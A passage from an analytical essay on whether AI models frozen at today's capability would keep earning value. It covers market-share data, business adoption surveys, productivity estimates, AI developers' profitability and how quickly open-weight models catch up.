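The simple formula also leaves out price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability, adjusted for speed and other features, fell by 71 percent a year. At that rate, capability that costs $10 today would cost $2.90 in a year and 84 cents in two. The fall came almost entirely from new models, because developers rarely changed the price of a version already on sale. Price changes explain almost none of the share that older versions lost.

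If models stopped improving, new ones could still win customers by being cheaper, though not by being more capable. The size of this effect is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues' estimates of buyers' sensitivity to price range from 0.69 to about 2. At 0.69, a model that costs half as much as an otherwise identical one would get 1.6 times the other's sales. At 1.87, one of the higher estimates, it would get 3.7 times. Existing models could therefore keep losing customers after capabilities stopped improving, which would hurt their sellers but not buyers.

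### Customers who stay

An earlier study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), found that some customers are much more loyal than these averages suggest. It grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many were still using it later. Most groups left quickly, but about 40 percent of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who adopted the same models later were less likely to stay.

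Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after the shoe that fits only Cinderella. They argue that customers try each new model on problems that earlier ones couldn't solve. When a model works, they build their systems around it and have little reason to look further. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never gained a loyal group of users, perhaps because they were not the first to solve anything important. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later came back, possibly after finding that the alternatives suited their work less well.

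If this explanation is right, it supports both the plateau argument and Ball's objection. A model that solves a problem can keep its customers after better models arrive, but those customers came because it could do something earlier models could not.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of the requests, so they could not check whether the loyal users had found a model that solved a previously unsolved problem. They also counted users as retained if they used the model at all in a later month. A firm that moved 95 percent of its work to a newer model would still count, so retention could stay high while the older model's share of revenue collapsed. Five months is also short compared with the many years in the plateau argument.

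### Cheaper than the best, but seldom old

Many buyers choose models well below the frontier. In August 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored more than 10 percent below that week's best model on Artificial Analysis' index. His data covered only the most-used models and ended in May 2026. In a separate snapshot from August, six models handled 80 percent of the tokens. Weighted by use, they averaged 77 percent of the frontier score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

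Token counts are a poor measure of what buyers value, because a cheap model can process enormous amounts of text for little money. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a service much like OpenRouter, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* uses American firms' spending records. The table compares shares of tokens and spending around July 2026.

| Models | Compared with | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
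|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | All models on Vercel's service | 30% | 65% |
| Four open-weight developers' | All models on Vercel's service | 36% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All Anthropic models in Ramp's data | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All OpenAI models in Ramp's data | 25% | 23% |

Buyers on Vercel's service sent a large part of their routine volume to cheap models but spent most of their money with a developer whose tokens cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. They seem to decide first how capable a model the task needs, then look for a good price at that level.

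Demand is limited even for the most expensive models. Fable 5 was the most capable model on sale when it came out, but two months later its share of firms' spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11 percent, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that some firms had made cheaper models the default for all staff, and that frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from 53 to 45 percent within a few weeks. Ramp counts all Opus, Fable and Sol models as frontier models.

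Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that frontier models' overall share of spending still rose, from 67.7 percent in September to 69.5 percent in October. But customer support teams accounted for much of the recent growth in AI spending, and Kharazian expects them to favour cheaper, faster models.

Buyers who don't need a frontier model often switch to a new model that does the same work for less, rather than keep an old one. On Vercel's service, 81 percent of July's tokens ran on models that had not been available there six months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a very cheap model, handled nearly a fifth of all tokens, although all of DeepSeek's models together had handled less than 1 percent in April. These buyers' choices show that many jobs don't require the most capable model available, but not that people will keep using today's models for those jobs.

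Like the shares on OpenRouter, the 81 percent partly reflects growth in total use. If total use grew a little more than fivefold in those six months, the older models could have lost no use and still ended up with 19 percent. Vercel reports that volume doubled from May to July alone. But customers were also changing models. Three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July.

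Ramp's customers held on to some older models for longer. In July, they spent four times as much on Claude Opus 4.6 as on the newer Opus 4.7, and more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on the newer Sonnet 5, according to a breakdown reproduced in Willison (2026). The listed shares add up to only 63 percent, so it is unclear what they are shares of, but this does not affect the comparison between versions.

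### Who is missing from the records

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. The average account uses more than five models, and seven in ten use models from at least two providers. A company that has tested one model thoroughly and written it into its procedures will probably switch less often, and big companies with their own contracts do not appear in OpenRouter's data. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their figures as applying to customers who can easily leave.

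People who use ChatGPT or another developer's application are also missing. Zhang and colleagues expect older models to lose those users at least as fast, because the developer usually changes the default model when a new one comes out. The switch is little evidence of whether the old model was good enough, since most of these users did not choose it.

Tunguz's figure is also skewed because it leaves out the many firms that buy frontier models directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Weaker models probably get a smaller share of tokens in the whole market than on OpenRouter.

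Ramp's data include direct purchases from the developers, but according to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in the data, and most of that 1 percent are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Programming, where older models lose share fastest, also makes up half of OpenRouter's classified tokens. Across all office work, older models might lose share more slowly, closer to the slower rows of the table of uses, but nobody has comparable sales data to check.

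The accounting office from the earlier example would not appear in these records as a buyer of models, because its software supplier chooses the model. When the supplier moves to the next version, the office might notice a slightly different style in its letters.

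## How long adoption takes and what fixed capability would yield

OpenRouter's customers replace their models within months, but only about a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau in late 2026 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Supporters of the plateau argument think existing models could still produce a lot of value as more businesses adopt them. They are right if slow adoption has little to do with the models' shortcomings and the work that businesses haven't yet given to AI is worth a lot.

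### Measuring the overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) estimates the capability overhang by comparing people on the same $20-a-month Plus plan. It measures how many reasoning tokens ChatGPT produced for them, which are the working it writes before an answer. A heavy user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Each of the heavy user's messages used almost three times as many, so heavy users must also have sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times the median.

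The same publication reports that 19 percent of active users on paid Enterprise plans had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used a reasoning model, and 12 percent had never used search.

Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that a count of reasoning tokens doesn't show whether anybody became more productive, and that the 19 percent may have jobs with no data to analyse. It also points out that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary if everyone used AI more. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's Fidji Simo, whose companies both sell AI, arguing around then that models could do far more than people asked of them.

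OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy, though it thinks the true gap is larger. A more basic problem is that the measure compares users with one another, whereas the overhang is the gap between what the models can do and what people use them for. The ratio would still be seven if everybody doubled their use of reasoning, and it wouldn't show that a useful feature was being missed if everybody ignored it. A median user who wants recipes and polite emails may already be getting all that a model can offer them.

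Lack of need is a less likely explanation for the 12 percent who had never used search, because nearly every office has questions that a model can't answer reliably from memory. The trial in which consultants made good drafts worse is also better evidence of an overhang than token counts are, because it measured the loss in quality.

### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau's survey is the longest official record of AI use by businesses in the United States. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to between 17 and 18 percent. Under the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025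 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The wording changed again when an executive order required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share was 25.0 percent at the start of November, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

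Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with payments data from Ramp and a McKinsey survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. data.europa.eu publishes an official adoption rate for the European Union.

| What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
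|---|---|---|
| EU businesses using AI | 2025 | 20% |
| US employers that used AI in the last two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 41% |
| US firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | Early 2026 | 69% |
| Organizations of McKinsey's respondents, regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

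The Census Bureau counts every business equally, and most are small, while 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Counting by workers narrows the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that the 18 percent of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 percent of employment. People also use AI at work whether or not their employer has adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work.

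If the Census share follows an S-shaped curve and keeps the pace of its first eleven months under the broader question, it will pass 50 percent around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in 2033. Less than a year of data is weak support for a seven-year projection, but it suggests that most firms will make at least some use of AI within a few years.

Firms are taking longer to get much out of AI than to adopt it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey that winter, 95.7 percent of businesses reported no change in employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. A European Commission survey in October 2026 found that 42 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI or related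 management software, but most of them called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

### What firms have to change

Suppose the accounting office decides to let model B reconcile its clients' accounts. Somebody has to connect the model to the bank records and ledgers, and clean up years of expenses that different employees filed under different headings. The staff have to write down rules they have so far kept in their heads. The partners have to decide who checks the results, and find out whether their insurer will pay if a wrong entry gets a client fined. A better model could help connect the records and clean up the expenses, but it can't settle who is liable.

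*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that European firms' use of AI is associated with higher productivity, most clearly for image recognition and automated processes. Its foreword warns that firms also need skills, data, investment and organizational change before they see measurable gains. Adoption is even slower in regulated work. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists device regulation, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and licensing boards as obstacles in medicine, and notes that American liability law hasn't settled who pays when an algorithm misses a tumour.

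Economists often compare AI adoption with the adoption of electricity. Many early factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. This saved little besides some fuel. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor, which let them build single-storey plants and arrange the machines in the order of the work. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why productivity figures did not yet show gains from computers. AI Frontiers puts the whole process at about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

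Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described the effect on statistics as a productivity J-curve. Suppose the accounting office has ten employees and assigns one to spend a year tidying the ledgers and writing instructions for the model. The other nine serve clients, so the office's measured output per employee falls by 10 percent. The statistics count the tenth employee's wages but don't count the instructions as output, although the office will use them for years. Once all ten are serving clients again and each does 20 percent more work than before, measured productivity is well above its starting level. Plotted over time, it dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

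The executives' reports of no effect are weaker evidence against AI's value than they seem, because executives would report the same thing early in the J-curve. They would also report it if AI didn't help much, so the J-curve can explain why gains might be late but doesn't show that they will come.

#### Where electricity is a poor guide

There are good reasons to expect adoption to take less than 40 years. Models need no new wiring or buildings. A software supplier can add one to a product that thousands of offices already use, and the offices may not have to do anything. Models can also do part of the installation themselves, for example by writing the code that links two databases. AI Frontiers suggests they might speed up paperwork for regulators too.

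A motor does the same thing every time someone switches it on, so an owner in 1920 didn't have to employ anyone to check that it was turning the right way. Firms that have to check a model's work will get less from it and may see no reason to reorganize around it.

Electricity kept improving while factories adopted it, which is the most awkward difference for the plateau argument. Motors got better and power became far cheaper, and computers improved even more during their own adoption. Some of the delay therefore came from waiting for a better or cheaper product, and some of the eventual gain came from the improvements. Many technologies have spread slowly, but hardly any important ones stopped improving in their fourth year and then spread for decades.

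### What a fixed level of AI is worth

Economists use Hulten's theorem to estimate the value of a given level of technology. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's work that the technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. If AI makes a tenth of all work 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 3 percent.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the rule to the next ten years. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks, and another that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of such tasks within a decade. Multiplying these gives 4.6 percent of all work. Early trials of AI assistants suggest an average saving of 27 percent on labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks. The calculation is then

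0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is a gain of about 0.7 percent in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Spread over the decade, it would raise annual growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate slightly because the trials covered tasks with clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings on tasks that are harder to learn, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person.

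An Anthropic estimate from November 2025 bears even more directly on a plateau, because it assumes that neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves. Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without help. The average was 1.4 hours, and Claude put the time saved at 80 percent. Anthropic weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time and by the occupation's share of all wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. If the whole economy took up these uses over ten years, labour productivity (output per hour) would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year, and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1 percent.

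#### Which inputs make the difference

Anthropic's estimate of total factor productivity growth over a decade is about 15 times Acemoglu's. One way to see why is to calculate how much of the economy's work AI would have to speed up to produce Anthropic's result. The formula uses the logarithm of the speed-up. An 80 percent time saving lets a worker do a task five times as fast, and ln 5 is 1.61. Growth of 1.8 percent a year adds up to 0.18 in logarithms over ten years. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 gives 0.11, so Anthropic's result is about what one would get if AI sped up 11 percent of all work fivefold and left the rest unchanged.

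The table applies Anthropic's formula to every combination of the authors' figures for share of work and saving. Each entry is the extra growth in labour productivity, in percentage points a year for ten years.

| | 27% saving (Acemoglu) | 80% saving (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of work affected (Acemoglu) | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 11% of work affected (Anthropic) | 0.35 | 1.8 |

The result increases by a factor of about 2.4 down each column and about 5 across each row. The two estimates differ mostly in how much time AI saves on the tasks it helps with.

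The 80 percent figure is almost certainly too high. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't account for the time people spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends, and that people tend to bring it the tasks it is good at. Claude's estimates of task length are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, and it tended to overestimate short tasks. Anthropic cites controlled trials with time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some in which AI slowed people down.

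Acemoglu's 27 percent has the opposite problem because it comes from models that are now several generations old. In Merali's trial, which used newer models, the average model cut task time by about 45 percent. If 11 percent of work were affected, that saving would add about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Anthropic also lowered its own estimate after it began recording, in its Economic Index of January 2026, how often Claude succeeds at a task. It said this gives a more accurate picture of how productivity will change. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, allowing for failures cuts the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 1.0. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years, or just under 0.5 points a year, although they were presumably counting on better models.

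It therefore seems reasonable to guess that models like those of 2025 would add 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade, leaving output per hour 5 to 10 percent higher. The models of late 2026 can do more, so they should yield a larger gain even if capability stopped there, but nobody has repeated the calculation for them.

With a fixed model, the extra growth also stops once everyone has adopted it, but output is permanently higher. The length of the adoption period affects only how soon the economy reaches that level. If universal adoption took twenty years instead of ten, Anthropic's 1.8 points a year would become 0.9 and the final level would be the same.

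These calculations cover only jobs that people already do. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from electricity and computing came from reorganizing production, which its method can't predict. If firms find new ways of working with existing models, both estimates could be too low.

### What continued progress would add

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people, so the size of the human population limits both production and research. In Agent World, AI can do any worker's job, so a firm can add workers by buying more computing power. Sytsma simulated both worlds many times from 2025 to 2045, with different assumptions about the cost of computing, how much society invests in it and how productive each AI worker is.

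Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. A few runs with explosive growth pull that average up, and the median difference was 2.6 points. Over twenty years, an extra 2.6 points a year would make an economy that otherwise grew at 2 percent about 1.7 times as large. The average ratio across the simulations was around 3.6. Tool World grew only about 0.2 points a year faster than it would have without AI, which is close to Acemoglu's result.

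The study states that neither world is a forecast. Agent World assumes that AI is safe, that each AI worker is one to ten times as productive as a person, and that nobody resists the change. In Tool World, the tools keep improving, so it doesn't represent a plateau either. The frontier models of December 2026 already finish some work unattended, so freezing them would leave the economy somewhere between the two worlds. The 3.8 points are best read as an upper bound on the annual loss from a freeze.

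Most of the advantage in Agent World comes from research. Growth accelerated sharply when AI agents made up over 90 percent of researchers, but improved only a little when they made up 10 to 50 percent. If that is even roughly right, freezing AI at its present level would forgo most of the potential gain, because today's models help with research but still need people to direct it.

The economist Charles Jones expects much less from progress over the next decade or two, according to a summary of his article in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* on Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. The growth rate has stayed about the same even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the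 power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Jones explains this by applying the weak-link argument to the whole economy. Once one input becomes abundant, the scarce ones limit growth. Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, so even free software would not transform it. In one of his illustrations, machines take over all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of all inputs to production, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

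That is about the same total gain as Anthropic's original estimate, in which present models speed up only 11 percent of all work. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about substitution. In Anthropic's formula, the economy can shift towards whatever AI makes cheaper. If people instead needed every kind of work in fixed proportions, the same fivefold speed-up would raise output by about 10 percent instead of 20.

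Weak links therefore support one half of the plateau argument but weaken the other. If land, energy, regulation and human attention hold the economy back, a better model can't help much in the next ten years, and a freeze would do less economic harm than AI developers suggest. But the same constraints also reduce what existing models can add. In the longer run, a freeze could slow growth, since Jones's history suggests it may have taken that whole series of inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent.

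### Fifteen years of uptake

Suppose that existing models, once everyone uses them fully, would add $1 trillion a year to an economy, and that nothing about them ever changes. Uptake follows an S-shaped curve from 5 percent of the potential at the start to 95 percent after fifteen years:

uptake = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.39(*t* − 7.5)))

Here *t* is the number of years since the start, so uptake reaches 50% after 7.5 years. Each year's gain is $1 trillion times that year's uptake.

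| Years | Uptake at the end | Gain over the five years | Share of the fifteen-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 27% | $0.7 trillion | 9% |
| 6 to 10 | 73% | $2.5 trillion | 33% |
| 11 to 15 | 95% | $4.3 trillion | 58% |

About 91 percent of the gain comes after year five, even though the models are no more capable in year fifteen than in year one. Discounting future gains at 5 percent a year lowers that share only to 87 percent. The exact shape of the adoption curve makes little difference, since the share would be 89 percent if uptake rose in a straight line from zero.

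The gains over the next five years depend on where the economy is on the curve now. If the Census figure of 25 percent measured uptake in this sense, the economy would already be near year five, and the next five years would bring $2.5 trillion instead of $0.7 trillion. But the Census Bureau counts a firm that drafted one letter with AI last week the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. The executives' hour and a half of AI use a week suggests that the economy is at an earlier point.

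The example shows that a frozen model could deliver most of its value long after the freeze, as premise 4 requires. But it assumes that uptake will approach 100 percent. If firms stopped at 50 percent because the models weren't reliable enough for the rest, every gain in the table would be about half as large, but the share arriving after year five would stay the same.

### Firms that are waiting for better models

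A plateau would also speed up firms' adoption of AI. Suppose setting up model B for a new task would cost the accounting office $6,000 and save it $3,000 a year. Over five years, the office would come out $9,000 ahead. But if it expects a model next year that costs only $2,000 to set up, it can wait, lose one year's saving and come out $10,000 ahead over the same period. With models improving several times a year, waiting is often sensible. A plateau would remove the reason to wait, so the office would go ahead now.

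A second office has the same setup cost, but its work is more delicate and somebody has to check every entry, so it saves only $1,000 a year. With today's models it would lose $1,000 over five years. It might still go ahead if it expected a new model after two years that worked with the same setup and made the checks unnecessary. It would then save $1,000 a year for two years and $3,000 a year for three, which would leave it $5,000 ahead. If models plateaued, the project would lose money and the office would cancel it.

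Which kind of office is more common depends largely on how often the models are already good enough. AI Frontiers sees firms' hesitation to extend AI across their operations as a sign that they don't find it reliable enough, and evidence from freelance projects and Epoch AI's own tasks supports this for demanding work. For letters, summaries and routine code, unreliability is a less convincing explanation for the delay, and the cost of reorganizing probably matters more.

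Surveys of firms' plans suggest that little would change at first, because firms seem to carry out plans they have already made. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper with a similar result for the following winter, when just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months and just over 21 percent later reported doing so. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives expected use of 20 to 23 percent for the months up to May 2026, and actual use half a year later was in that range or slightly above it. These surveys don't measure how many of the firms without plans to use AI are waiting for better models.

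A plateau would help most where approval is slow. Half of the closed models in Zhang and colleagues' data were available for 16 months or less. A hospital that spent a year testing such a model could use it for about four months at most before starting again with its successor. If developers kept the same model on sale for a decade, hospitals, insurers and regulators would need to examine it only once, and training courses and written instructions would stay useful for as long. The cause of the plateau would also matter. After a collapse in funding, firms making wider cuts might drop even those of their own AI projects that would have paid off.

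Adoption could therefore finish sooner but reach less of the work. In the example above, suppose a plateau lets firms complete the S-shaped curve in ten years instead of fifteen, but they miss two fifths of the potential gain because the models never become reliable enough to deliver it. The economy gains about $3.0 trillion over the first ten years, nearly as much as the $3.2 trillion in the original example. Over fifteen years it gains $6.0 trillion instead of $7.5 trillion, and the gap widens every year after that.

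## Who would earn the money if progress stopped

The companies that trained the models might not receive any of those trillions. Premise 5, that someone can keep earning from existing models, is about company profits, so evidence that the models remain useful can't establish it.

### What GPT-5 earned

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate for one generation of models. Epoch AI published the study in January and revised it in March. OpenAI doesn't report its income by model, so the study counted everything the company sold from the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, until GPT-5.2 replaced it on December 11.

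OpenAI's revenue over those four months was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to run the models cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30 percent (plausibly 25 to 45), compared with 60 to 80 percent at typical software companies. Staff, marketing and administration cost another $1.7 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research and giving Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate deal.

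OpenAI also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. GPT-5 earned back about two fifths of that before OpenAI replaced it. Research can't be cleanly assigned to a single model, but counting from an earlier date would only lower that share. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's quick replacement to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

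A plateau would have given GPT-5 more time to repay the $5 billion. At a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, repayment would have taken ten months if prices and sales held. The table shows what happens if prices fall, starting from monthly revenue of $1.5 billion and computing costs of $1 billion. The last column shows how much use would have to grow to keep the payback period at ten months, if computing costs rose in proportion to use.

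| Price cut | Monthly revenue at unchanged use | Monthly gross profit | Months to repay $5 billion | Growth in use needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 billion | $0.50 billion | 10 | None |
| 10% | $1.35 billion | $0.35 billion | 14 | 1.4 times |
| 20% | $1.20 billion | $0.20 billion | 25 | 2.5 times |
| 30% | $1.05 billion | $0.05 billion | 100 | 10 times |
| 33% | $1.00 billion | Nothing | Never | No growth is enough |

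Ten months is also optimistic because it counts only computing costs. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, the company would have about $75 million a month left to repay the research, which would take more than five years even at the original price. A company with nothing new to launch could probably cut some of those costs, so the true repayment time would be between these two estimates.

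OpenAI could also have cut some of its computing costs, 40 to 50 percent of which came from free users. Without those users, it could have lowered prices by 60 percent or more before losing money on paying customers. But the free service is also OpenAI's main form of advertising, so without it the company would eventually lose subscribers. Cheaper hardware would also reduce costs, but rivals would get the same saving and could pass it on to their customers.

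### Each model as its own company

Dario Amodei has argued that developers have a sound business despite their losses. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes him from an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In Amodei's simplified example, each model costs ten times as much to train as the one before and earns twice its training cost the year after it is trained. The last row of the table adds a year in which the developer trains no successor.

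| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | n/a | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, with training stopped | $20 billion | Nothing | +$20 billion |

Every model makes money, but the company's losses grow because it is always paying for a much larger successor. If that spending stopped, the company would make a profit.

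Amodei acknowledges that the example leaves out the cost of running the models. A model with revenue of twice its training cost needs a gross margin of 50 percent to repay that cost. GPT-5 was below both figures, with revenue of 1.2 times its $5 billion research cost and a margin of about 30 percent.

The argument holds even if some research continues. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on serving customers and earns $2 billion, a gross margin of 50 percent. It sets this year's research budget equal to next year's serving costs. If its computing triples every year, it spends $3 billion on research and loses $2 billion. If its computing stays constant, it spends $1 billion on research and breaks even. If research ends, it makes $1 billion. These results exclude staff and other costs.

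According to SmarterX, a firm that teaches businesses about AI, Amodei expects the industry to settle into using about half its computing for training and half for serving, with a gross margin of about 75 percent on serving. In the example, that margin would mean $4 billion in revenue, with $2 billion left after research. SmarterX doubts the 75 percent figure.

Anthropic's finances have since moved closer to what Amodei described. Tunguz calculates that in 2024 the company spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that it had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according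 to the research firm Sacra.

Those computing costs include research as well as serving, so Anthropic's customers now pay for both. Other costs still take up most of the remaining revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, excluding the cost of paying employees in shares. Sacra's figures, which include that cost, show an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. Ending research spending would probably make Anthropic very profitable, at least until its rivals caught up.

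### How soon rivals would catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models.

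The lag is somewhat longer on other measures:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder to train for.
- In a history of open models by SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

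Even a lag of ten months would be only just long enough for GPT-5 to repay its research at full price.

These figures describe followers when the leading models were still improving, and catching up should be easier once they stop. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and they would have more time to do so. The argument that cheap models converge on the best ones as returns diminish also suggests that followers would catch up. A collapse in funding could leave the lag in place, though, because open-weight developers need money too. An agreement to stop at a fixed level would protect the leaders only if it also kept everyone else from reaching that level.

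Amazon has a particular reason to keep going. It sells computing, so it can profit when people run a free model on its machines.

Once a model's weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to it without research costs to recover. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot launched the model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, compared with 58 for Opus. If Anthropic had to match that price, its gross profit on the same sales volume would fall by two thirds if its gross margin had been 75 percent, and to zero if it had been 50 percent.

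The actual margin may be closer to the higher figure. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who puts the cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. At those figures, prices could fall by 70 to 80 percent and revenue would still cover the cost of computing. That margin would help Anthropic survive a price war, but it also gives rivals plenty of room to undercut its prices.

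### What might hold prices up

Competition might stop well before that point. Sevilla and colleagues note that industries with only a few sellers often have high profits, and that developers could settle into separate niches. On OpenRouter, halving a model's price would not win over all the customers of an otherwise identical rival. A hospital that has spent a year testing one model is unlikely to switch to another for a small saving.

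Consumer applications also benefit from users' habits. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅网. Its advertising revenue had grown from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but that was only about 6 percent of OpenAI's total revenue. Advertising could become more important in a plateau because it depends on how many people use the application, not on having the best model.

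Prices would probably fall first for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation, and describes their competition with closed models as more about economics than ability. The accounting office's letters are this kind of work. Closed models would be better protected in jobs where mistakes are expensive and customers will pay for a long record of good results.

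Developers could also stop selling their best models and keep them for their own use. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that developers can't raise prices much, because customers switch easily and open-weight rivals catch up within 6 to 12 months. It suggests they might earn more by going into business themselves, for example in financial trading, where firms make about $200 billion a year. An advantage in trading is worth most when nobody else has it, so in a plateau this plan would work only until other trading firms could download a model just as good.

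### Who would gain

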